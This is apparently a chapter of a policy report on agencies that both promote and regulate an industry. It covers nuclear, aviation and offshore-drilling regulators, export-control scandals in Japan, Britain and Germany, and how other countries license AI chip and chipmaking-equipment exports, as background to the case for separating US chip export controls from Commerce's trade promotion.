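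One remedy is to stop rewarding the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure one task well. A second remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. In the example, two agencies with 50 hours each would restore the value to 2,500. The minister could then reward the sales agency without drawing staff away from checks, and if the reward led its staff to work 60 hours, the value would rise to 3,000.

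Civil servants earn roughly fixed pay, but their agencies face other incentives. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009), a study of agencies with several goals, lists bigger budgets and wider powers among the rewards and hostile hearings in Congress among the punishments. Biber concludes that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure if it conflicts with one that is easier to measure and better rewarded. This can happen even when the industry has no hold over the officials and they sincerely want to achieve both goals.

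The argument for separating regulation from promotion depends on the two goals conflicting, since one agency can pursue goals that help each other without much trouble. If Jensen Huang were right that chip sales to China serve American security, promotion and control would support each other, and much of the objection to Commerce's dual mandate would disappear.

### Giving another agency a say

Congress can also correct an agency's bias toward one goal without breaking the agency up. In 1964 it took away the Forest Service's power to designate wilderness areas, partly because critics thought the service cared too much about timber. From 1970 it required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. The agencies hired biologists and other specialists to write the studies, and Biber argues that these new employees changed some agencies from within.

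A third approach is to have a different agency comment on decisions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower dams, had long put quick approval ahead of its duty to consider the environment. In 1986 Congress required it to take the comments of fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, whose statistical study Biber summarises, found that FERC then consistently imposed more environmental conditions, and that the increase was associated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies. They did not account for lawsuits, which may also explain part of the increase.

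The agency in charge can ignore such comments, and officials are often reluctant to criticise another department when it hurts them politically. The departments that review American chip licences have more power than the wildlife agencies because they can outvote Commerce on appeal, but they too have influence only if they take part.

### The Atomic Energy Commission, 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan recounts in *Structured to Fail* (2012) that critics complained through the 1960s and early 1970s that its safety programmes were too weak. In 1974 Congress gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The 1973 oil embargo had also made a separate energy research agency attractive, so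 safety was not the only motive.

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, four years after the split. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator's practices. Many of the same people were presumably still doing the work in much the same way.

The industry and many in Congress later complained instead that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was too slow and cautious. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set deadlines for licensing decisions, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners. These steps brought back some of the pressure to promote nuclear power without merging any agencies.

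### The Federal Aviation Administration, 1996

In aviation, Congress changed the regulator's statutory duties but did not move the agency. A ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, and critics accused the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of having been too easy on the fast-growing airline. That autumn Congress removed promoting air travel from the FAA's list of priorities and put safety first. The lawmakers who settled the final text said they wanted to address public suspicion of a conflict between promotion and safety, not to change the agency's organisation or functions.

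The change was incomplete. Biber quotes a provision from the 2000 edition of the federal code that still required the FAA's administrator to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

American air travel became much safer over the next two decades, but much of the improvement came from better aircraft and the sharing of safety data. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees, and congressional investigators criticised its oversight. Rewriting the FAA's mandate had not given it the engineers to do that work itself. BIS similarly depends on Nvidia for information, and a new statement of purpose would not change that.

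### The Minerals Management Service after the Gulf oil spill

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a spill of several million barrels in the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency into three because its missions conflicted. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* argues that combining these functions in 1982 led directly to the spill.

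Carrigan disagrees, most convincingly about revenue collection. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and 0.4% in Louisiana, while 5% of its engineers and investigators worked in Colorado and 69% in Louisiana. The offshore staff did not even give the revenue office corrected production figures to check what companies owed, so they are very unlikely to have been bending safety rules to raise revenue.

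The MMS was notorious for misconduct, including sexual relationships between its employees and people in the industry. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports Carrigan's point that the misconduct occurred largely in the revenue unit. But Carrigan also describes a 2010 inspector general's report that found employees of the Lake Charles office, which oversaw drilling, had accepted meals and hunting trips from companies until about 2007. Splitting an agency does not change where its inspectors come from, and one Lake Charles employee explained that almost all the inspectors there had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

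The conflict between safety and developing offshore oil is harder to dismiss. The leasing and safety staff worked closely together in one division. Carrigan concedes that this made it possible for development to crowd out safety, but mainly blames political pressure and public opinion for the agency's emphasis on development. *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that the MMS sped up permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. A separate safety regulator would have faced the same politicians, but it would not also have been responsible for selling leases.

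The revenue office became independent in October 2010, but separating leasing from safety took another year. In 2016 GAO reported that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement.

### Japan's nuclear regulator and the treaty rule

Until 2012, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power and licenses the country's exports. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty that Japan had joined, requires an "effective separation" between the functions of a nuclear regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The treaty does not require the two to be in different ministries. Members review one another's reports, but there is no penalty in the treaty for falling short. In 2007, a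 team from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged NISA effectively independent and suggested that Japan make its independence clearer in law.

Four years later a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission that Japan's parliament appointed called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

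But NISA's place in METI cannot be the whole explanation. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside METI and was responsible for checking NISA's work, had stated in 1990 that plant designs need not allow for a long loss of power. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but gave NISA the figure only days before the accident. An independent regulator might have asked for it sooner.

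In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the Environment Ministry. The law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so they have less reason to please a future employer. The authority wrote stricter standards that every reactor had to meet before restarting. In 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor, at the Tsuruga plant.

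The regulator's conduct changed more clearly in Japan than in the three American cases. But the public had just lived through a nuclear disaster, which might have made NISA stricter even without being separated from METI. A 2023 law also gave METI back some influence by letting it decide whether reactors may run for more than 60 years, although they still need the regulator's safety approval.

### What a comparison of 144 agencies found

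Famous disasters are a poor sample for judging dual-mandate agencies, because people rarely investigate the structure of those that have had no accident. Carrigan therefore compared 144 American federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 government programmes between 2002 and 2008. The scores, from 0 to 100, rated how well each programme had met its goals.

| Agency's work | Number of agencies | Average score |
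|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and something else | 38 | 47.9 |

Mixed agencies scored about nine points lower than the other two groups combined. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if there were no real difference. After Carrigan adjusted for funding and for either the agency's political leaning or its parent department, the gap was 9.5 points, about a fifth of the average mixed agency's score. Most other combinations of work had no clear effect, so having several jobs did not by itself explain the lower scores.

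However, the mixed agencies did about equally badly at both kinds of work, averaging 49.0 for regulation and 48.2 for everything else. This does not fit the usual account, in which such agencies promote well and regulate badly. One possible reason for the poor performance is confusion about priorities. In staff surveys, 29% of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. Carrigan found that this confusion explained only part of the performance gap between mixed agencies and others.

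The scores are limited evidence. President George W. Bush's budget office awarded them, and agencies with a conservative reputation did markedly better. The scores measure whether programmes met their targets, not whether a regulator prevented a disaster. The mixed group also included any agency that combined regulation with other work, even if it did not promote the industry it regulated.

Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), examines a situation closer to the one at Commerce. It found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. When an agency had to both support and restrain the same target, staff uncertainty about priorities partly explained its poor results.

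### What separation costs

The Interior Department created the MMS in 1982 to solve problems that had arisen under an earlier separation. Two agencies had shared the management of offshore oil, and a congressional committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". One of them, a scientific agency, also collected the royalties, so badly that the government lost several hundred million dollars a year. When the department separated leasing from safety in 2011, it partly restored the division it had abolished to solve those problems.

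*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that one agency with competing missions can do better than two when the work needs coordination. In the earlier example, if each of the two agencies spends ten hours a week exchanging information, the 60 hours of sales work and 50 hours of checks shrink to 50 and 40, and the value is 2,000. That is more than the 900 of the lopsided ministry, but less than the 2,500 of a single ministry whose minister never rewarded orders.

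Splitting an agency also spreads scarce experts more thinly. This would matter less for chips if BIS moved as a whole, because its licensing officers and investigators could stay together. They already work apart from Commerce's sales staff, and Carrigan's evidence on the MMS suggests that such separation within an agency can protect everyday work. But Carrigan concedes that this evidence does not rule out interference by senior officials who oversee both sides, as Howard Lutnick does at Commerce.

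### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

Nuclear, aviation and drilling regulators mostly protect people in their own country from accidents there. The regulators can inspect the plant or aircraft, and the people at risk can vote. Chip controls apply to buyers abroad, where BIS has few officers, and chip diversion is much harder to count than plane crashes. The theory therefore predicts more neglect of chip enforcement than of air safety, which strengthens the case for separation.

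Chip controls are also a tool of foreign policy, which weakens the comparison with these regulators. A nuclear regulator that excused a power company from an inspection in return for Chinese magnets would cause a scandal. Governments openly make such trades with export controls, sometimes with good reason. A commission built like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would make those bargains harder. It would also take a diplomatic tool away from the officials who conduct diplomacy, and few presidents would agree to that.

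Domestic oversight of large training runs would be much closer to nuclear safety regulation. Inspectors could reach the developer and the data centre, an accident could harm the country's own citizens, and no foreign government would be bargaining over the permit. The treaty's separation rule would therefore suit this oversight better than it suits export licensing.

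## Export scandals under trade ministries in Japan, Britain and Germany

Japan, Britain and Germany all had export scandals in the same period, while a trade or economics ministry handled licensing, and all three governments left licensing with that ministry. In Japan, the economy ministry had approved a notorious sale to the Soviet navy. Japan took nuclear safety away from the ministry after Fukushima but has never taken away export licensing.

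### Toshiba Machine's propeller mills

Western countries and Japan coordinated their controls on sales to communist states through COCOM, an informal committee in Paris. Its members were not supposed to supply the Soviet bloc with machine tools that move along three or more axes at once, because such tools can cut complex curves precisely. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million. The Soviet navy wanted to use them to make smoother propellers so that its submarines would be quieter.

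Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) approved the export because Toshiba Machine lied on its application, declaring a simpler, two-axis model bound for a civilian plant in Leningrad (King's College London, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case*, 2014). MITI could have caught the lie, because the declared model did not appear in the company's sales brochures (Wrubel, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, 1989). No inspector questioned the application, and no official noticed that a different machine left the country.

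According to the Japanese account, a trading-firm employee who knew about the sale tried and failed to get money for keeping quiet, then wrote to COCOM after December 1985. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reports that MITI then took the company's denials at face value. The public learned of the affair in April 1987 from a Detroit newspaper.

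It is harder to say how much MITI's interest in exports had to do with this. Wrubel repeats Japanese press reports of a memo in which a MITI official supposedly told Toshiba Machine how to get round the COCOM rules, but the memo may only have explained the rules, as officials everywhere do for applicants. An earlier case, in which the shipbuilder Ishikawajima-Harima sold the Soviet Union a floating dock that could lift 80,000 tons, is stronger evidence. MITI let the licence stand although Japan's Defense Agency had suggested that the dock could have military uses. If the agency had held the licensing power, it would presumably have acted on that concern.

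MITI's legal authority was also weak. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that the ministry had acted illegally when it refused to let 19 items go to an exhibition in China. According to Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied Japan's controls in about 1990, the court held that MITI could restrict exports only for economic reasons. The ministry continued to refuse licences on security grounds, and exporters rarely objected. But MITI had good reason to avoid disputes with them, because a court might overturn its refusals and the ministry had only about 40 people for all its export control work.

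The computer controllers for the milling machines came from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. Kongsberg told Norway's trade ministry that the controllers were for less sophisticated machines. By Wrubel's figures, six officials oversaw all of Norway's export licensing. King's College London adds that Kongsberg's links to the state made investigators reluctant to pursue the case further. As Kongsberg's owner, the government itself stood to profit. Moving licensing to the defence ministry would hardly have helped, because Kongsberg also developed missiles with the Norwegian navy.

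Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide to be of much use.

### How Japan responded

Trade minister Hajime Tamura blamed "a handful of irresponsible individuals" for Toshiba Machine's sales, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. But an American law firm that investigated the sales concluded that the company's top management had authorised them, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The three-year time limit for prosecuting the machine sales had already run out, so prosecutors could charge the company and two executives only over parts and software (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*).

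A 1987 amendment gave MITI the power to refuse exports for the sake of international peace and security. It also raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, lengthened the time limit for prosecution to match, and made attempted violations a crime. MITI's licensing staff grew from 40 to 103 in about a year. Even with the larger staff, Japan processed more than 320,000 applications in 1989, or about 3,100 per person, compared with 174 per position at the American bureau in 2023. However, most of the Japanese applications were probably routine, and MITI's local branches did some of the checking.

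The law also required MITI to exchange views with the Foreign Ministry, but a senior Foreign Ministry official told The Christian Science Monitor that it was "entirely up to" MITI whether to bring the ministry a case. An American source called MITI's continued dominance the system's main flaw and wanted commercial, security and foreign-policy agencies to argue over licences, as they did in Washington.

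Even so, MITI behaved quite differently after the Toshiba scandal. Before it, when the police asked about a suspicious sale, the ministry had always told them that the sale broke no rules. By 1988 a police official was calling the ministry very cooperative. Nomos Corporation counted at least five further prosecutions within three years, compared with no more than three in the 35 years before the scandal. The police started one of these cases, over reactor material for East Germany, and then took it to MITI.

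The reform therefore worked fairly well at first, but fear of the United States may have been much of the reason. Congress was threatening to shut Toshiba out of the American market, and trade with the United States made up about 38% of Japan's total, compared with 1.3% for the Soviet Union, so a ministry that cared about exports had an unusual commercial reason to be strict.

### Matrix Churchill and the Scott Report

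In Britain the government deceived Parliament over exports to Iraq. Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned machine-tool maker in Coventry, sold Iraq computer-controlled lathes that could make shell parts. The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) licensed the exports after consulting the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. Ministers had announced guidelines in 1985, during the Iran-Iraq War, that barred selling either side lethal equipment, or other defence equipment that would significantly help it prolong the war.

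Alan Clark, the trade minister, disliked the guidelines. In January 1988 he met machine-tool makers and encouraged them to stress peaceful uses when they applied for licences, although the government already had intelligence that such machines were going to Iraqi munitions factories. After the war ended that year, Clark and two other junior ministers, William Waldegrave of the Foreign Office and Lord Trefgarne of the Ministry of Defence, relaxed the policy on Iraq without telling Parliament, as *The Scott Report* (Oxford University Press) recounts.

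The DTI was not solely to blame, because the two departments that might have restrained it agreed to the change. The journalist Paul Foot wrote in an essay (Marxists Internet Archive, 1995) that arms exporters had considerable support in both the defence and trade ministries. Foot was a hostile source, but the ministers' careers support his claim. In 1989 Clark and Trefgarne swapped departments, and Clark was no stricter about exports at Defence than he had been at Trade.

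Poor circulation of intelligence made matters worse. According to Statewatch's *Changes in intelligence after Scott inquiry*, only ministers and the most senior officials at the DTI received intelligence reports until mid-1989, which excluded the staff who read the applications.

Customs and Excise, a separate department, prosecuted three Matrix Churchill directors for deceiving the government about the machines' purpose. The trial collapsed in November 1992, after Clark conceded in court that he had encouraged the makers to stress peaceful uses although he did not believe the uses would be purely peaceful. Ministers had also signed certificates to withhold government documents from the defence, and some of those documents showed how much the government knew.

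Prime Minister John Major asked a senior judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate. Scott's inquiry took evidence from 268 witnesses over more than three years, according to Hansard (1996), the record of parliamentary debates. No minister resigned, although Scott found that ministers had deliberately failed to inform Parliament of the policy. He accepted that Waldegrave had not meant to mislead.

Scott also attacked the law behind the licences, an emergency Act of 1939 that gave ministers almost unlimited power over exports. Parliament had made the Act permanent in 1990 without opposition. In a speech reported in The Independent's *Labour feels the sting of Scott's criticism*, he called this history "an abuse of executive power" and a failure by Parliament.

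The DTI then led the review of its own powers, with help from the Ministry of Defence. It had also supplied the inquiry's secretariat, according to The National Archives' catalogue. The review resulted in the Export Control Act 2002, six years after Scott reported. The Act sets out the purposes for which ministers may control exports, requires an annual report to Parliament, and extends controls to electronic transfers of technology and to arms brokers. Licensing stayed with the DTI in practice, but the Act gives the power to "the Secretary of State", which in British law means any Secretary of State. A prime minister can therefore move licensing to another department without a new Act, whereas the American statute names the Secretary of Commerce.

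### Imhausen-Chemie and the plant at Rabta

Imhausen-Chemie never applied to West Germany's economics ministry for a licence for its work on a Libyan poison-gas plant. The company sold know-how for a chemical plant to a Hong Kong firm for 32.4 million marks. In a 1989 report to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the government conceded that such a sale needed no licence. It was also legal for German engineers to help build a chemical weapons plant abroad. The plant's control system could be exported without a licence too, and its manufacturer had received an official certificate confirming this, according to a 1990 reply to the Bundestag.

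In July 1985 the German embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that Imhausen's Hong Kong project was really for Libya and might produce poison gas. The Foreign Ministry sent the tip to the economics ministry, whose licensing office found no application from Imhausen in its files and took no further action. Searching the files could not show whether Imhausen was exporting without a licence. That required a visit to the company, which nobody made for more than three years.

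Ministries that did not promote trade did little better. By May 1988 the foreign intelligence service had written about 20 reports on Libya's chemical weapons. The Foreign Ministry received all but three, while the Economics Ministry received only eight. When American diplomats named Imhausen that month, the Foreign Ministry suggested an audit. The Finance Ministry, which ran the customs service, declined because the American note lacked detail.

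In November, after US officials had confronted Chancellor Helmut Kohl in Washington, the economics minister urgently asked for an investigation. Customs investigators replied that they had too little evidence of a crime. The Finance Ministry ordered an audit on 29 December, when it expected the story to appear in the press. Much of the business was legal, so it was not surprising that the auditors found no illegal exports at first.

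The American senator Jesse Helms claimed in a Senate speech that German officials knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters (Helms 1989, *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*). He had no direct proof, but his claim would explain why several ministries were slow to act. He also said that 45 engineers from Salzgitter had designed the plant. The German government owned Salzgitter, so, as in the Kongsberg case, the state had a financial interest in the business.

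In 1990 a court sentenced Imhausen's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison. By then the government was rewriting the law, and the Bundestag's *Bericht der Bundesregierung über die Verschärfung der Kontrolle des Exports* (1992) describes the reforms. A "catch-all" clause required a licence for any goods, listed or not, if the exporter knew they would be used to make weapons. Germans who worked on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons abroad faced up to 15 years in prison. Each exporting company had to make a senior manager personally responsible for compliance.

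Licensing staff rose from about 70 to 228 by early 1992, and parliament approved another 202 posts. Customs audits of exporters went from 405 in 1989 to 1,051 in 1991.

In 1992 the government also moved licensing out of the Federal Office of Economics and into a new Federal Export Office. This gave licensing its own staff and budget, but both offices answered to the economics minister. Less than nine years later, in 2001, the government merged them into the agency now called BAFA, which also gives grants to businesses.

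### Three remedies and the cases that followed

| | Japan | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the export went ahead | The company misdescribed it | Ministers secretly relaxed the policy | Much of it needed no licence |
| Main legal change | Security became a valid ground for refusal | Stated purposes and annual reports | Catch-all clause and heavier sentences |
| Who gained influence | Foreign Ministry and police | Parliament | Customs investigators |
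| Who licensed afterwards | MITI | DTI | Economics ministry |

Each remedy suited the failure that prompted it. More inspectors would not have stopped Clark and his colleagues, and annual reports to parliament would not have stopped Imhausen. In Japan and Germany, weak laws and too few staff contributed more to the failures than the choice of ministry did, and both governments could fix those problems without moving export control to another ministry.

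The German reforms did not stop every sale. Libya began a second poison-gas plant, at Tarhuna, and prosecutors investigated three Germans for allegedly supplying Siemens control systems between 1990 and 1993, while the new rules were still coming in. In the Bundestag's *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen* (1996), the government also acknowledged that a German firm had exported tunnelling equipment worth 3.4 million marks to Libya. Prosecutors dropped that case because they could not prove that the firm knew about the plant, and the need to prove knowledge is the main weakness of any catch-all clause. A court did convict another businessman in 1995 for trying to export goods to Libya, though the goods never left Germany.

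In 2006 Japanese police arrested executives of Mitutoyo, a maker of precision measuring machines, for exporting machines to Malaysia without a licence. International inspectors had found one of the machines in Libya's nuclear programme. Mitutoyo had understated the accuracy of its products, much as Toshiba Machine had understated the number of axes on its machines, and the ministry had again failed to notice.

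These lapses do not show that another ministry would have done better. None of the three countries tried one, and a deceitful exporter can fool a defence ministry too. In one British case, an official in the business department was more cautious than the Foreign Office. In 2016 the head of the export licensing unit, then part of that department, advised suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia over the bombing of Yemen. The Foreign Office wanted the sales to continue, and they did. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had assessed the risks unlawfully.

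Police can also enforce export controls too aggressively. In 2020 Tokyo's security police arrested three men from Ohkawara Kakohki, a maker of industrial dryers, over exports to China. The economy ministry had doubted the police's reading of the rules. One of the men died of cancer after months in detention, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the arrests had been illegal.

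## Who licenses chips and chipmaking machines in other countries

In most places that matter for the supply of chips, as in Japan, Britain and Germany, the ministry that licenses exports also promotes trade. The table shows who licenses exports of dual-use items, including chips and the machines that make them.

| Place | Licensing body | Ministry | Does the ministry promote trade? | Who else has a say |
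|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Foreign trade minister; a customs office takes the applications | Foreign Affairs | Yes | Intelligence services advise |
| Japan | The ministry | Economy, Trade and Industry | Yes | Foreign Ministry gives its views |
| Taiwan | International Trade Administration | Economic Affairs | Yes | Unclear |
| South Korea | The ministry, with a technical agency | Trade, Industry and Resources | Yes | Other ministries advise |
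| Singapore | Singapore Customs | Finance | No | Police help to investigate |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Controller | Investment, Trade and Industry | Yes | Unclear |
| China | The ministry | Commerce | Yes | State Council and Central Military Commission approve bans |
| Germany | BAFA | Economic Affairs and Energy | Yes | Foreign Office advises |
| Britain | Export Control Joint Unit | Business and Trade | Yes | Foreign Office and Ministry of Defence advise |
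| Israel | Export Control Agency | Economy and Industry | Yes | Defence Ministry licenses sales to military users |
| Australia | Defence Export Controls | Defence | Arms only | Foreign affairs department advises |
| Sweden | Inspectorate of Strategic Products | Independent agency under Foreign Affairs | Yes, but the agency does not | Security and intelligence services supply information |
| Norway | Directorate for Export Control and Sanctions | Foreign Affairs | Not mainly | Foreign Ministry sets policy |

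In Britain, the business secretary decides each export licence on the advice of the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, according to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). Officials meet if an adviser recommends refusal, but the advisers cannot outvote the business department. On paper, this gives the department more power over a disputed licence than the US Commerce Department, which other departments can outvote.

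### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines

ASML sells two main kinds of lithography machine. Chipmakers use its extreme ultraviolet machines to make the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to export them to China since 2019. Its deep ultraviolet machines use older technology, but manufacturers can still make fairly advanced chips with the better models by printing each layer in several passes.

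On 8 March 2023 Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch minister for foreign trade and development cooperation, told parliament that the government would restrict exports of some deep ultraviolet machines too. Her letter gave security as the reason and did not mention China. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch slap further restrictions on chip technology exports* (2023) described the decision as an apparent response to American pressure. The government published the final rules on 30 June, and they took effect on 1 September. Schreinemacher said the delay would give companies time to adapt, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

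Her post was in the Foreign Ministry, but Dutch foreign trade ministers also promote Dutch exports and lead trade missions. Even so, her successor, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, told parliament in February 2024 that the government had recently refused ASML export licences because it feared Chinese military use, as Toby Sterling reported for Reuters.

The next minister, Reinette Klever, extended the rule to more machines in September 2024. She announced the change on a Friday, and it took effect the next day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The short notice probably cost ASML little, because the United States already controlled exports of those machines. Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* reported that ASML expected no effect on its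 earnings.

Japan's trade ministry, METI (the successor to MITI), made the equivalent decision. In March 2023 it announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing thin films and etching circuits. It published the final text on 23 May, and the controls took effect on 23 July. The trade minister said they were not aimed at any particular country, but exporters face lighter procedures when they ship to a group of friendly countries that excludes China.

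In November 2025, METI published an amendment that revised the list of controlled goods and added cases in which exporters need no licence, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter Issue 61* (2025).

### Taiwan's blacklist and South Korea's memory chips

In June 2025 Taiwan's International Trade Administration added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its export blacklist. Taiwanese companies now need government approval to ship anything to them. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the agency put the new list on its website without announcing the change, and that the economics ministry confirmed it only after Bloomberg noticed.

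Huawei and SMIC were among 601 additions to Taiwan's export control list, which brought the total to 10,844 organisations and people. The agency said it mainly follows the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The agency added another 279 names that September.

Taiwan's government has stronger security reasons than most to keep advanced chips from China, yet it added Huawei to its export control list six years after the United States did. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) links the timing to new guidance on Huawei's AI chips that the United States issued in May. It also reports that local firms expected little effect because they had already cut back business with Huawei and SMIC.

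American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. But in 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, and TSMC stopped supplying the customer that had apparently ordered it. A blacklist might not have caught the order, because it wasn't placed in Huawei's name.

South Korea matters because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. Its trade ministry licenses dual-use exports under the Foreign Trade Act, and a specialised agency helps companies work out whether their products need a licence. A separate commission handles nuclear items, and the defence procurement agency handles arms.

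The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had more influence than Korea's trade ministry over the most sensitive sales to China. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory that Korean companies make with American technology. Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to bring certain equipment into their factories in China. The ministry's record is therefore weak evidence of what it would do without American rules.

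### Singapore's fraud case and Malaysia's permit rule

Singapore Customs, which issues export permits, is part of the Finance Ministry, while the Ministry of Trade and Industry promotes the economy. Fortune (2025) reported that police and customs officers raided more than 20 places and arrested nine people in February 2025. Prosecutors charged three of them with fraud. A fourth person later faced a similar charge, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026).

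The case concerns servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, which Dell and Super Micro supplied to Singapore companies and those companies sent on to Malaysia. Prosecutors accuse two of the men of lying to the manufacturers about who would receive the servers, in a fraud worth an estimated $250 million, according to Chambers and Partners' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the authorities did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025).

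None of the reported charges is for breaking an export control. Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, although it does not want companies to use Singapore to evade them. Prosecutors can charge fraud instead, but then they have to show that someone deceived the supplier. If a supplier knowingly helped to send chips to China, there might be no fraud to prosecute. This limit comes from the law, so keeping enforcement outside the trade ministry doesn't remove it.

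Malaysia's trade ministry licenses chip exports and also tries to attract companies that build data centres there. On 14 July 2025 the ministry announced that exports of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit, including chips that only pass through the country. The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* reports that companies must give at least 30 days' notice if they suspect misuse. The ministry described the rule as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to its main control list.

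The rule came a week after reports that Washington might restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). Malaysia needed American chips for its data centres, so its trade ministry had a commercial reason to be strict, as Japan's did after the Toshiba affair.

If Malaysia hoped to avoid American restrictions, it succeeded for only 16 months, until the BIS rule of November 2026.

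Malaysia's rule is also an awkward fit for AI safety. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) explains that the ministry used a catch-all clause for goods that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The clause would not cover a reckless training run with no link to such weapons. The rule also applies only when chips leave or pass through Malaysia, so a Chinese developer could still use chips in a Malaysian data centre remotely.

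### China's commerce ministry and rare earths

China's Ministry of Commerce promotes exports and also licenses dual-use items. In 2025 it enforced controls harshly enough to stop car factories abroad.

In December 2024, China's commerce ministry restricted exports of critical minerals to the United States and, for the first time, extended its controls to companies outside China, according to GSIS's *Strategic Minerals, Strategic Leverage*. The measures were a response to new American limits on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. The ministry added controls on five more metals in February 2025.

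In April the ministry required licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Manufacturers use the magnets in electric motors, and China makes about nine tenths of the world's supply. Exporters had to find out who would use the magnets and for what, and officials were slow to approve applications. By May, China's magnet exports had fallen by about three quarters from a year earlier. Ford and Suzuki were among the carmakers that paused some production.

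In October the ministry announced a much wider rule, which would have covered foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. The ministry would have reviewed uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential case by case. China suspended the rule under the trade truce.

The ministry responsible for increasing China's exports imposed the controls even though Chinese magnet makers lost sales. This shows that a trade ministry can be strict when the country's leaders want it to be, but not how it would act when leaders are divided or undecided, as they seem to have been over Megaspeed. China's controls also helped its trade negotiators, and officials relaxed them once they had a deal. A control meant to prevent dangerous AI development would need to stay in place after a trade truce.

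### Licensing outside a trade ministry

Australia's Department of Defence licenses exports of both arms and dual-use items. But a defence ministry that licenses exports may also promote them. In 2018 the Australian government set out to make the country one of the world's ten largest arms exporters and put a new export office in the same department. This gave the department the job of both promoting and licensing weapons exports. The dual role matters little for AI chips, because Australia does not make them in significant numbers.

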